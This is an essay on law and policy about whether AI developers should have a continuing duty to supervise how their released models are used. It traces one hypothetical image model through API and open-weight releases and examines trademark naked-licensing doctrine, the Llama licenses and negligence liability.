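# Whether releasing an AI model should carry a continuing duty to supervise its use

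## How AI models are released and what a duty to supervise would require

An AI model is a computer program whose behavior depends mostly on numbers it acquired in training, called weights. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model and change it by training it further. The company that builds a model, its developer, can release it by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting customers send requests there, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. In both cases, other people use the model in ways the developer did not choose. They build products on it and adapt it to new tasks, and some use it for fraud or harassment.

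A duty to supervise would legally require a developer to monitor how people use its model after release and to act on what it finds. The law could enforce this duty with fines or damages. A developer that neglected it could also lose legal protections, such as the right to enforce its license or trademark, or the defense that the user caused the harm. What the duty would require depends largely on how the model reached its users, so this section follows one model along each route.

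### One model, three releases

Suppose a developer trains Heron, a model that draws pictures from written descriptions, and releases it on the same day through an API, as weights under a license with use restrictions, and as weights under a permissive license. Real companies do something close to this. According to *Welcome to the Forest* (2026), Black Forest Labs sells its FLUX.2 pro image model through an API and publishes the weights of FLUX.2 dev for non-commercial use. It offers the smaller of its two FLUX.2 klein models through the API, from 1.4 cents an image, and as a free download under the permissive Apache 2.0 license.

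An API, or application programming interface, lets one company's software send requests to another's. Suppose a greeting-card company builds an app on Heron. When a user asks for a fox in a raincoat, the card company's server forwards the request to the developer's server, which runs Heron and sends back the picture. The weights never leave the developer. If the card company wants a house style, it may be able to pay for fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples), which also happens on the developer's machines. The developer can read each request and look at each picture, though it may be able to trace them only to the card company's account, not to the individual user. It also has a legally enforceable contract with the card company. Developers commonly attach an acceptable-use policy, a list of forbidden uses, to such contracts. Black Forest Labs has a *Usage Policy* that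 supplements its terms of service, and it last revised both the policy and its *FLUX API Service Terms* in August 2026.

More parties handle the restricted weights. The developer uploads them under a license to a host such as Hugging Face, a website where people share models. A license is an owner's permission to do what the owner could otherwise forbid, and this one comes with use restrictions, such as a ban on harassment, like those in responsible AI licenses. Some developers also require people to complete a form before downloading. Anyone who wants Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* must share contact details, agree to the license and acknowledge the acceptable-use policy.

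An adapter then downloads Heron, fine-tunes it on watercolors and uploads the result, which is a derivative model. Under Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must include the license, and the recipient gets their rights directly from Black Forest Labs. Terms like these give a developer legal ties to people whose names it doesn't know, since someone can get the model from the adapter without filling in the developer's form. Models are redistributed in practice too. For example, another Hugging Face account has uploaded its own copy of the larger klein model's folder, including the license file.

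Now the card company adopts the watercolor version. The company may need a further agreement, because Black Forest Labs and some other developers forbid commercial use without one. The image service Invoke had such an agreement in 2025, and Invoke's *Flux [dev] Model Commercial Use Terms* bound its paying users in turn. The card company runs the weights on its own machines or pays a hosting company to run them, so the developer never sees the request for a fox. If the user runs Heron on a home computer, nobody else sees anything. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), by lawyers at Cooley, warns business clients that a company that runs the weights itself takes on the monitoring, the content safeguards and the security work.

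When the weights are released under a permissive license, the same people handle the model, but the MIT and Apache 2.0 licenses let them use it for any purpose and require little more than keeping a notice. The adapter may sell the watercolor version, and an army may use it. The developer keeps its copyright and its trademark in the name Heron. Whoever runs the model is responsible for safeguards. NVIDIA, for example, hosts a version of the Apache-licensed klein model, and on its *flux.2-klein-4b* page it tells users to add their own content filters, abuse monitoring and access controls.

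The developer might still use Heron's model card, the document that describes a model and its intended uses, to ask people not to make pictures of real people with the model. But Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) says that model cards are not enforceable contracts and that licenses do not generally refer to them.

People often call both kinds of downloadable Heron "open source", which is usually wrong. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. "Open-weight" is more accurate. *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, breaks an AI system into eight components, each of which can be more or less open. Weights are one of them. Another, operational control and records, matters at least as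 much for supervision, because a developer can do little to supervise use it has no record of.

Each party that handles a model can do something about misuse. At a workshop in April 2024, the nonprofit Partnership on AI and the code-sharing site GitHub asked experts to sort safeguards by role. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* uses the example of sexual images of people who never consented to them. The developer can screen the training data, the developer and adapter can both build in filters, the host can refuse models made to produce such images, and the product builder can detect the images and let users report them. A host that also runs models for its customers can monitor use much as a product builder can. But when the work is divided, each party may leave it to the next. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second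 *International AI Safety Report* that it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

### The reach of open weights

Heron has one adapter, while popular models have tens of thousands. Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models on its site in 2025. The 200 most popular models account for 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads each.

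The largest family is Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported more than 3 billion downloads in six months. Downloads don't equal users, and automated systems inflate the counts. The number of derivative models is a better guide to what a supervisor would face, though it varies with the definition. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen. Hugging Face's own August count, which Constellation Research quotes, is 151,448, with 180 to 210 new derivatives appearing each day. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each new derivative would need 30 to 35 hours to review one day's additions, and would still miss those that were never published.

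These models are also close to the best that companies keep behind APIs. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a common index on December 3, 2026. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, lagged by 177 days. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at four months in May. The lag is longer for hacking skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) puts it at six to seven months, and the British government's AI institute estimates four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

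These figures all concern language models, and the gap may differ for image models like Heron. But if the figures are roughly right, a rule that covered only API releases would govern a given level of ability for about three to seven months before people could download a similarly capable model and run it unobserved.

### What "supervise" could mean

Supervision covers at least four activities, and a developer can do some without the others. Watching use means looking at requests and outputs, or searching public sites for derivative models and products. Enforcing terms means acting against someone who breaks them, by closing an account, asking a host to take a model down or going to court. Warning users means telling the people who have the model about a newly discovered danger. Withdrawing or repairing the model means taking it out of circulation or replacing it with a corrected version.

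A company that offers a model through an API can carry out these activities together. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* describes a team that monitors use of the company's products, and the company may respond to a suspected violation by issuing a warning, slowing or limiting access, or ending it. Once the weights are released, these activities no longer go together.

| | Heron through the API | Heron's restricted weights | Heron's permissive weights |
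|---|---|---|---|
| Watch use | Read requests and pictures on its own servers | Search public uploads and products; receive complaints | The same |
| Enforce terms | Close the account; sue on the contract | Find the violator, then go to the host or a court | Few terms to enforce beyond notices and the name |
| Warn users | Write to every account holder | Write to those who filled in the form | Post a public notice |
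| Withdraw or repair | Change or switch off the model for everyone at once | Remove its own upload; order people to stop using copies | Remove its own upload |

The last row does not show that a developer's legal power over a model can exceed its practical control. Black Forest Labs reserves the right to end its non-commercial license at any time by giving notice, after which the holder must stop using the model. This gives it the legal power to recall every copy, but Bengio and colleagues explain that nobody can actually recall published weights. A host can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but determined ones will find the file elsewhere, and a developer cannot make anyone install a repaired version. Under Apache 2.0, the developer lacks even the legal power, because that license is irrevocable for those who comply with it.

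A duty to supervise would begin after pre-release testing ends. Black Forest Labs (2026), for example, hired an outside firm, Cinder, to try to make its models produce child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images at several stages of development. The results of such tests would affect which harms the developer could later claim it had not foreseen.

### What a developer could lose

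Imagine an app builder takes the restricted Heron, retrains it to make nude pictures of real people, and sells the service under the Heron name. A woman who finds herself in the pictures writes to Heron's developer, which does nothing for a year.

One penalty would be forfeiture, the loss of a legal right because of one's own conduct. If the developer finally sued the app builder for breaking the license or misusing its trademark, the court would reject the claim. The immediate benefit would go to the app builder, and the woman would get nothing. Developers already try to protect themselves from this risk in their licenses. Under the closing "General" clause of Black Forest Labs' non-commercial license, the company's failure to enforce a provision "will not operate as a waiver" of it. A forfeiture rule would have to override such clauses.

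The law could instead remove a defense. If the woman sues the developer, its best argument is probably that the app builder committed the wrong deliberately and in breach of the license. If the law barred that argument, she would still have to prove the rest of her case. The license's disclaimers are of limited use against her because she never agreed to the license.

The remaining penalty is financial. A regulator could fine the developer for ignoring the complaint without proof of injury, and the state would keep the money. The woman would receive damages only if she could show that the developer's neglect contributed to her harm. The developer might then try to recover what it paid from the app builder, since licenses such as Black Forest Labs' require users to cover the company's losses from their misuse. It could lose the ability to do so if it had also forfeited its license rights.

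These penalties fall on different developers. Forfeiture most affects a developer who wrote many restrictions and neglected them. If the app builder had started from the permissive Heron, the developer would have had almost nothing to forfeit except the trademark. The developer could be fined or lose a defense whichever copy the app builder used.

### Four views and the facts they depend on

The trademark view is based on the rule against naked licensing, under which an owner who lets others use its mark without adequate control over quality can lose the mark. By analogy, a developer who sets limits on a model and never polices them should lose the power to enforce them. On the tort view, named for the law of civil wrongs, a developer should pay for harm that it could have foreseen and prevented after release. Supporters of the open-source view respond that whoever chooses a use is responsible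 for it, and that the developer's part ends with publication. The control view, based on franchise law, makes each party answerable for what it actually controls.

Some of this disagreement is about values, but it also depends on three questions of fact. The first is whether developers can enforce limits on use at all. If even a diligent developer cannot, forfeiture punishes a failure that nobody could have avoided. The second is how much a developer can see and stop once the model is released. The more it can see and stop, the more it must do under the tort and control views, while much of the open-source view's appeal comes from the belief that developers can see and stop very little. The third is how developers would respond to a penalty. They might supervise more, but they might also drop their use restrictions, stop publishing weights, or deliberately avoid learning what people do with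 their models.

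## The trademark argument that an unsupervised license should cost the owner its rights

Buyers rely on a trademark to know whose product they are getting. Under the American rule against naked licensing, an owner who licenses a trademark without controlling the quality of what is sold under it can lose the trademark. The law rarely takes away a right because someone failed to supervise a permission they gave, so this rule is a natural model for anyone who thinks AI developers should police the limits they publish.

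### What the statute and the courts require

The trademark lawyer Pamela Chestek points out in *Let's Kill the "Naked License" Defense* (2014) that the term "naked license" does not appear in the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. Courts derive the rule against naked licenses from two sections of the act. Under section 5, a "related company's" use of a mark counts in the owner's favor, as long as it does not deceive the public. Section 45 defines a related company as anyone whose use of the mark the owner controls with respect to the nature and quality of the goods or services.

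Section 45 also defines abandonment. An owner abandons a mark by giving up its use for good, or by conduct, including inaction, that makes it the generic name for a kind of product or causes it "otherwise to lose its significance as a mark". The second definition depends on the conduct's effect on the mark, and Congress did not list failure to supervise as abandonment in its own right. Judges added that rule, and whether they should have is still disputed.

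The clearest example is a family dispute over the name of a bridal shop. Eva Sweis opened Eva's Bridal in Chicago in 1966, and relatives later opened other shops under the same name. Two of them, Said and Nancy Ghusein, sold their branch in the suburb of Orland Park to Nayef Ghusein for $10, plus $75,000 a year for the use of the name. When the license expired in 2002, Nayef stopped paying but kept using the name, and Said sued him in 2007. Said lost because the contract gave the couple no say in how Nayef ran the shop, and Nancy admitted in sworn testimony that they had never tried to influence how he ran it.

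On appeal, the Ghuseins argued that they had no reason to supervise Nayef because they had never doubted his standards and he sold dresses from the same designers as before. The federal appeals court in Chicago rejected this in 2011, in *Eva's Bridal Ltd. v. Halanick Enterprises, Inc*. Chief Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that "quality" in this area of law means consistency. Kentucky Fried Chicken doesn't need a Michelin star to have a valid trademark, because a customer at one branch knows what to expect at the next. Stocking the same designers proved little, since a department store might stock them too. Safeway, he wrote, could not license its name to a corner grocery just because both sell Coca-Cola. The amount of control an owner needs depends on the business and on what customers expect. Easterbrook saw no need to be more exact because the Ghuseins had exercised no control, and the ruling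 let Nayef go on using the name for free.

An owner can lose its trademark rights by failing to supervise a license, even a free one. The Freecycle Network, a nonprofit that Deron Beal founded in 2003, helps people give away unwanted things through local online groups. When Lisanne Abraham started a group in Sunnyvale, California, that October, she asked Beal for a logo. He emailed back that she could take one from the website, "just don't use it for commercial purposes". Two years later the network ordered the group to stop using the name and got Yahoo, which hosted the group, to shut it down. The group sued and won without a trial.

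The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld that result in *FreecycleSunnyvale v. The Freecycle Network* (2010). Judge Consuelo Callahan asked whether the owner kept a contractual right to control quality, whether it actually controlled quality, and, if not, whether it could reasonably rely on the licensee to do so.

Even if Beal's email was a license, it did not give the network the right to inspect the group or to end the license if Abraham used the logo commercially.

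The second question took more work because the network could cite many rules. Its moderators had voted for a standard, "Keep it Free, Legal & Appropriate for All Ages", and its website listed points of etiquette. It also relied on the ban on commercial use and on Yahoo's terms of service, which prohibited conduct such as spam and harassment. Callahan counted none of these as quality control. Local groups interpreted the standard differently and could rewrite the etiquette. The commercial ban had nothing to do with how well a group did its job. Yahoo's terms covered every Yahoo group, whatever its purpose. Even if all these rules had concerned quality, the network had not enforced them.

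On the third question, the owner must have a close working relationship with the licensee. Callahan's examples from earlier cases include a licensor that made 90 percent of the components its licensee sold, and siblings who had been in business together for seventeen years. Beal, by contrast, had spoken to Abraham on the phone and sent her an email. Callahan added that trust in a licensee is never enough without some other sign of control.

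But owners do not lose their marks easily. Courts treat abandonment as a forfeiture and demand strict proof, though judges disagree about whether that means "clear and convincing" evidence or the ordinary balance of probabilities. The naked licensing defense also fails in practice, as it did in a fitness-franchise dispute that Samet, Rodgers and Maerker described in *Fitness Franchise Hamstrings Naked Licensing Defense on Summary Judgment* (2024).

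### Extending the rule to AI models

Nobody appears to have applied this doctrine to AI models, in court or in print, so the trademark view is only a possible argument for now. The best case for it starts with what a developer gains from a use restriction.

Suppose the license on Heron's restricted weights forbids harassment and sexual pictures of real people. The ban reassures customers and gives the developer something to show lawmakers who ask about misuse. It also lets the developer choose when to sue violators. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Henderson and Lemley write that companies present such terms as key enforceable tools against misuse, especially in policy debates, and that California's AI Transparency Act requires some of them. Yet users break the terms regularly, and Henderson and Lemley found little enforcement beyond suspended accounts.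 The San Francisco City Attorney sued companies that had modified open models to make nude images of people without their consent, but the models' creators had brought no such case.

On this argument, a published restriction works much like a brand. Outsiders take it to mean that somebody enforces certain limits, and they are misled if nobody does. The developer is the natural party to enforce those limits because it chose the terms and holds the right to enforce them, and if it wants credit for the restriction, it should police it.

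Another argument for forfeiture is fairness to users. If thousands of people break a term and the developer ignores nearly all of them, it can still enforce the term against a competitor or a critic. Forfeiture would prevent this. Callahan writes that a trademark owner who does not enforce the terms of a mark's use "may forfeit his rights to enforce the exclusive nature of the trademark", a description that would fit AI licenses with little change.

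The three questions would apply fairly well to AI models: whether Heron's developer reserved a right to check what people do with the model, whether it did check, and, if it left the checking to someone else, whether it knew them well enough to trust them. The required control varies with circumstances, so a court need not demand more than a developer can do. A small developer might only need to search the main hosting sites now and then and answer complaints. The developer in the earlier example, which ignored a victim's letter for a year, would probably fail.

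Even a willing developer may not be able to supervise use well. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) starts from the same gap between published terms and practice but calls for better ways to track compliance.

### When a model license is also a trademark license

Trademark law applies directly, rather than by analogy, when a developer has licensed an actual trademark. But a license to use a model does not automatically include a license to use its name, as a dispute over database software shows.

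Neo4j sells a database program and also offers a free edition under the GPL and a variant of it, open-source licenses that let anyone copy, change and redistribute the software, provided they mark their changes. In 2018 Neo4j sued a former business partner, PureThink, for misusing its trademark. PureThink responded that Neo4j had abandoned the mark by letting anyone modify and redistribute a product called Neo4j without any quality control.

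Judge Edward Davila of the Northern District of California rejected this argument in a May 2020 ruling in *Neo4j, Inc. v. PureThink, LLC*. He held that open-source distribution does not by itself create a naked license, and he took the license's requirement to mark changes as evidence that Neo4j was trying to control the use of its name. But he let PureThink try again, in case it could show that Neo4j had failed to control people who were actually licensed to use the mark.

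In August, in a second ruling in *Neo4j, Inc. v. PureThink, LLC*, Judge Davila explained that the GPL licenses copyright, not trademarks. People who put the Neo4j name on their own modified versions had no permission to use it, so they were at most infringers, and an owner does not abandon a mark by failing to sue infringers. The licensing lawyer Heather Meeker, in *Neo4J Wins a Victory for Trademark Rights in Open Source Products* (2020), found the earlier ruling, from May, unsurprising. In her view, the actual work of maintaining quality is what matters for a brand, whatever the copyright license contains. According to the Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Files Amicus Brief in Support of Users' Rights under AGPLv3§7* (2025), a later appeal instead concerned whether users may remove restrictions that a licensor has added to the open-source terms.

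Most permissive releases do not put the owner's trademark at risk in this way. Kyle Mitchell, in *Trademark Undefined Behavior* (2022), calls the treatment of names an awkward hole in open licensing, and he raised the idea of a clause in which contributors would abandon any trademark in a project's name. Without such a clause, a developer that publishes Heron under the MIT license and never mentions the name has probably licensed no trademark and so has no trademark licensee to supervise.

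Meta took a different approach with Llama, its family of language models. Its *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) requires anyone who uses Llama to make or improve another AI model, and then distributes that model, to put "Llama" at the beginning of the model's name. Meta grants a trademark license for this purpose and claims the resulting goodwill. Its *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) has the same clauses. The requirement covers even a hobbyist's fine-tune, as well as a model that contains none of Meta's weights, if its maker trained it on text that Llama produced.

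Meta does the reverse for its other open-source projects. Its *Trademark Policy* forbids forks, which are independent versions of a project, from using Meta's marks in their names, on the grounds that trademarks let people "rely on the quality represented by the brand". The policy allows separate rules for particular marks, so it doesn't contradict the Llama license. But if Meta's reason is sound, it is hard to see why it shouldn't apply to Llama too.

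Under Callahan's three questions, Meta's contractual rights are better than Beal's were, because Meta can end the license of anyone who breaches the terms, and that person must then delete the model. However, the license gives Meta no right to inspect anything. Meta's acceptable-use policy limits what people do with a Llama model, but it sets no standard for how well a derivative must work or how closely it must resemble the original. Callahan dismissed the ban on commercial use and Yahoo's rule against harassment for much the same reason. Meta could reply that it wrote this policy for Llama alone, and that customers do care whether products with the Llama name are used for fraud. The point is arguable, which makes this a closer case than *Freecycle*.

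There is little public evidence of actual control. In its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, Meta asks people to report violations, and two small news sites report that it has acted at least once. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* describes a notice to a small volunteer project, on legal grounds that neither side has fully disclosed. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* adds that the project then removed its Llama derivatives from every repository it controlled. A court would want to know how many Llama-branded models Meta has ever tested or reviewed, since a reporting form and an occasional legal notice would not amount to inspection.

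Meta seems to have no chance of showing that it reasonably relied on its licensees to control quality. People accept the license by clicking a button or just by using the model, so most of them are strangers to Meta.

This suggests that the mark is vulnerable, but Meta has a good defense based on what buyers expect. Someone who finds "Llama-Watercolor" on an unknown account may take "Llama" to mean that the model was built from Meta's, and may not assume that Meta checked it. If so, very little control might be enough to keep the mark. In his May ruling, Davila quoted an earlier Ninth Circuit decision under which an owner without formal quality controls keeps its mark if the circumstances suggest that the public will not be deceived.

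It is also unclear who could bring the challenge. PureThink, unlike the strangers who modified the free edition, had a trademark license under a 2014 partnership agreement. Davila accepted that Neo4j might have neglected to supervise PureThink, but he did not let PureThink raise the point. He applied licensee estoppel, a rule that bars a licensee from attacking a mark over facts that arose during its own license. Anyone who distributes a Llama derivative under Meta's terms is also a licensee, so the people with the most reason to challenge the mark might be unable to. A company that had never accepted the license could still try to challenge it.

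Yet licensees won both *Eva's Bridal* and *Freecycle*. The Freecycle Network first argued estoppel on appeal, so the Ninth Circuit declined to consider it and left the question open. Meta's license sends disputes to the courts of California, which is in that circuit.

No court appears to have ruled on the naming clause, so its effect on the mark is untested. The clause may matter less with time. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer in August 2026 under the Apache 2.0 license. That license has no such naming rule. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), welcomed the change from "the janky Llama licenses of old".

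Losing the Llama trademark would do little to prevent misuse. Anyone could then call a model Llama, including the seller of a nude-picture app. The acceptable-use policy would still apply, because Meta imposes it through a contract and a copyright license, though copyright may not protect weights at all. A court or legislature would have to extend the rule well beyond trademarks to make a developer forfeit its use restrictions.

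### Whether neglect alone should cost an owner its mark

Chestek argues that the rule is not a good one even for trademarks. Section 5 of the statute gives owners a benefit if they control their licensees, but it doesn't require control or penalize owners who don't exercise it. The remaining ground for losing rights is abandonment, which under section 45 requires that the mark lose its significance. Under her reading, a court should therefore ask whether the mark has lost its significance to buyers, and the owner's carelessness matters only as a possible cause of that loss.

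She takes this reading from the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which adopted it in *Exxon Corp. v. Oxxford Clothes* in 1997. According to the passage she quotes, an owner who lets licensees depart from its standards can lose the mark, because the public will be misled and the mark will no longer be useful as information. But if buyers can still tell from the mark where goods come from, there is no reason to think anyone will be misled, and the owner keeps it.

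Chestek says that, by that standard, the courts decided both leading cases on the wrong evidence. In *Eva's Bridal* nobody asked whether the shops advertised together, had matching signs, or could send for a dress from each other, so we don't know whether customers thought they were dealing with a chain. In *Freecycle* the court took away the network's marks altogether after looking at its dealings with a single group. She thinks the group might well have won on better grounds, by showing that "freecycle" had become an ordinary word for giving things away.

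She also worries about what happens to consumers afterwards. The Sunnyvale group kept a logo very like the network's, so a donor who means to support one may give money to the other. If it would be unfair to make a licensee stop using a name, she wants courts to use narrower defenses that settle the dispute between the two parties without ending the owner's trademark rights.

The best reply to Chestek begins with the Restatement, a summary of case law that judges often follow. The Restatement concedes her factual point that buyers may well go on treating an unsupervised name as a trademark. But it reasons that the name is still misleading, because it suggests a connection with an owner who no longer controls the goods. On this view, the danger comes from buyers' continued trust. Diners who believe that a restaurant chain inspects its kitchens will be less careful than diners who know that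 it doesn't. If courts waited for proof that the name had lost its meaning, they would act only after enough diners had been served bad meals to stop trusting it.

This explains why the neglect is wrong, but not why the owner should lose the mark. After *Eva's Bridal*, two shops with the same name and no common management could both go on trading, which is what the rule is supposed to prevent. An order to supervise the licensee or end the license would protect customers better, so Chestek has the stronger case, at least on the remedy.

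Her reading of the statute also remains unsettled in the Ninth Circuit. The Freecycle Network argued that its opponent had to prove the mark had lost its significance, but it raised this too late for Callahan to decide. In August 2020 Davila faulted PureThink for failing to allege any such loss. If other judges follow him, a challenge to the Llama mark would need evidence of what the word now means to people. The word shows some signs of having spread beyond Meta's own models. Hugging Face notes that llama.cpp, a program written by people outside Meta, supported Muse Glimmer from the day of release, although Muse Glimmer is not a Llama model. Meta's naming rule probably adds to this spread by putting the word on models that Meta had no part in making. But a word can spread this way and keep its meaning as a brand, so a court would probably want a survey.

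### How far the analogy holds

The naked licensing doctrine exists to protect shoppers from a brand that misleads them. That purpose does not cover the woman in the earlier example, whose face appeared in the app builder's nude pictures, because she had bought nothing and had not relied on Heron's name.

Trademark law also sets the wrong standard of care for her case. Easterbrook said explicitly that an owner need only ensure consistent quality, not high quality. A developer that inspected every derivative of Heron and made sure that each produced equally convincing nude pictures would have met that standard. A duty aimed at misuse would need a standard based on harm.

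*Neo4j* raises a further difficulty, because a trademark owner must supervise its licensees but need not pursue people who never had permission. The app builder falls somewhere in between, since he took the model under a license and then did something the license forbids. A supporter of the analogy can say that supervision is meant for such cases, because a licensee who cuts corners has also gone beyond what the owner allowed. That seems right for people who accepted the license. It does not cover people who took the weights from an unofficial copy and never agreed to anything, and they are the ones the developer has the least hope of finding.

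A trademark owner who abandons a mark can no longer enforce it against anyone. If a developer lost its use restrictions in the same way, every user would be free of them, including the careful ones. A company with a legal department may obey a license that nobody polices, so a defender of forfeiture can't assume that an unenforced ban restrains nobody. A defender could also argue that the threat of forfeiture would make developers enforce their bans, but this assumes they would choose supervision over dropping the restrictions, which would be cheaper. Supervision can also make a licensor liable for what its licensees do, as franchise companies have learned.

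The rest of intellectual property law gives the analogy little support. An owner who fails to police a copyright or patent generally keeps it. Google's guide *Trademarks in Open Source* compares overly loose trademark licensing to waiving a copyright or publishing an invention before patenting it, but those are acts by the owner rather than failures to supervise.

In *Petrella v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a copyright owner's delay in suing could not bar her claim for damages over infringements in the three years before she sued, the period the statute allows. Paula Petrella had renewed the copyright in a screenplay behind the film *Raging Bull* in 1991 but did not sue until 2009. The Court applied the same reasoning to patents, where the period is six years, in *SCA Hygiene Products v. First Quality Baby Products* (2017).

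A defendant whom the owner has long ignored has some defenses. One is waiver, which means the owner knowingly gave up the right. Another is an implied license, a permission that a court infers from the owner's conduct. Estoppel applies when the owner misled the defendant into believing the owner would not sue, and the defendant relied on that. Unreasonable delay, or laches, can still limit orders such as injunctions in unusual cases.

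None of these defenses would help Heron's app builder much. The developer ignored one complaint for a year, well within the three years, and licenses often provide that silence is not a waiver. The app builder could hardly claim permission or reliance unless the developer had given him some reason to think his service was acceptable. Even if he succeeded, the restrictions would still bind everyone else. Copyright and patent law have a broader forfeiture, called misuse, but it applies to owners who claim too much, for example by using a license to stop customers from competing with them, and not to owners who fail to monitor use.

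This difference exists because the public takes a trademark as a sign that somebody is responsible for the goods, and the sign is misleading if nobody is. A copyright only lets its owner forbid copying, so nobody is deceived if the owner doesn't.

Supporters of the trademark view would reasonably say that a developer also communicates something by publishing a use restriction. If it tells lawmakers and customers that its license prevents abuse but never looks for abuse, it misleads them much as a trademark owner who doesn't supervise its licensees misleads shoppers. But canceling the restriction doesn't correct the false impression or help anyone who was harmed. A law against misleading claims could address the false impression directly.

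The argument also fails to separate two benefits that a developer gets from a ban. The developer can sue the app builder for breaking the ban, and it can cite the ban as evidence of its own good conduct when the woman sues. Forfeiture on the trademark model removes the first benefit, which might someday protect her, but the unfairness of an unpoliced ban seems to come mostly from the second. A court could instead let the developer enforce the ban against the app builder but not rely on it in its own defense. That would preserve the core of the trademark argument, that nobody should get credit for limits they ignore. The woman would still have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, and trademark law doesn't help her do that.

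## The view that a developer should answer for harm after release

Tort law governs when one person must compensate another for harm, including whether the woman in the app builder's pictures can recover anything from Heron's developer. Her most likely claim is negligence. She would have to show that the developer owed her a duty to take reasonable care, that it broke that duty, that the breach caused her harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. Supporters of the tort view think developers should face such claims whether they sell a model or give it away.

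Much of the writing in favor of tort liability is about the care a developer should take before release, in testing a model and deciding whether to publish it, so it doesn't automatically support a duty to supervise its use afterwards.

### Why giving a model away is no excuse

Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thinks people wrongly assume that the label "open source" protects a developer from being sued. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026), he traces the assumption to charitable immunity, an old rule that shielded charities from tort claims. He argues that the public benefit of a free model doesn't cancel the ordinary reasons for requiring care.

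*Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025), an earlier article about ordinary software, recounts the history of charitable immunity. Massachusetts adopted the doctrine in 1876, and about forty states had it by 1938. Most later abandoned it, partly because charities could by then buy cheap insurance and partly because judges saw no reason for victims to bear the losses from a charity's carelessness. In an influential 1942 ruling, a federal appeals court wrote, "One who undertakes to aid another must do so with due care."

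Once the immunity was gone, lawmakers worried that grocers and restaurants would throw food away rather than risk a lawsuit by donating it. California passed a law to protect food donors in 1977, and every state had one within about ten years. A federal law of 1996 protects people who donate apparently wholesome food in good faith, unless they cause injury through intentional misconduct or gross negligence (especially bad carelessness). No state gave donors complete immunity. The law of donated blood developed similarly. Nearly every state refused to impose strict liability (liability without fault) for infected transfusions but let patients sue for negligence.

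Choi thinks donated code is more like donated blood than donated food, because there is plenty of bad code and a shortage of skilled people to maintain it. He would hold code donors to a professional standard, based on what competent practitioners customarily do, or make them liable only for gross negligence. He says the same reasoning applies to open-weight models.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks generosity is a defense, but a weaker argument for supervision. A restaurant should check its soup before donating it, but nobody expects the restaurant to find out what happened to it afterwards. Bad soup also makes people ill without anyone else's help, whereas Heron harmed the woman because the app builder retrained it to. A shop that donates good kitchen knives would be a closer comparison. And since hardly anyone has sued over donated food, we can learn little from the food laws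 about how a negligence rule would work in practice.

The continuing duties in Choi's proposal fall mainly on the sites that host code, which he calls "code banks". He suggests that they might verify contributors' identities, scan for security flaws and remove harmful material. They might also flag abandoned projects, since about 18 percent of projects stop being maintained in a given year. A host can do this more cheaply than thousands of contributors can. If the same rule applied to models, Hugging Face would have to look for versions of Heron that make nude pictures, and Heron's developer would mostly be responsible for the quality of its own upload.

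David Atkinson, who teaches at the University of Texas, also opposes special treatment. He used to be a lawyer for the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes open models. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025), he argues that open generative models should meet the same standards as proprietary ones. He finds little evidence that open models benefit society more, and he doubts that they reduce a few large companies' control of the market. His one exception is a narrow safe harbor for genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions. Choi would also protect academic work, ideally by hosting it on separate sites so that nobody mistakes it for code that is ready to use. Heron's developer, which sells API access, would probably qualify for neither exception.

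Atkinson's main legal examples are copyright infringement, privacy violations and breach of contract, which developers mostly commit while collecting data, training a model and publishing it. His principle is harder to apply to what happens after release. If "the same standards" means reasonable care, an API developer must read its abuse alerts, while a developer that has published weights gets no alerts and must do whatever else is reasonable. If it means the same precautions, no developer could lawfully publish weights, because none can switch off other people's copies. The first reading is more plausible, but courts would have to decide how much supervision is reasonable for each kind of release.

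### Negligence in releasing a model and in watching it

The most detailed treatment of this view is *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan. He holds that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, and he thinks courts should build on it.

Ramakrishnan rejects a general rule of strict liability for misuse. Suppose a model teaches coding so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the theft, although it had only released a model that teaches well. Or suppose a university carelessly retrains a copy of a model's weights to diagnose rare diseases. He doubts that any court would blame the original developer unless it had some reason to expect the university to be careless. Developers keep only part of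 the benefit their models bring to society, so if they had to pay for all of the harm, they would make useful models less available. But he also calls it indefensible to say, as some in the industry do, that developers should never answer for misuse. He leaves the exact limits to later work.

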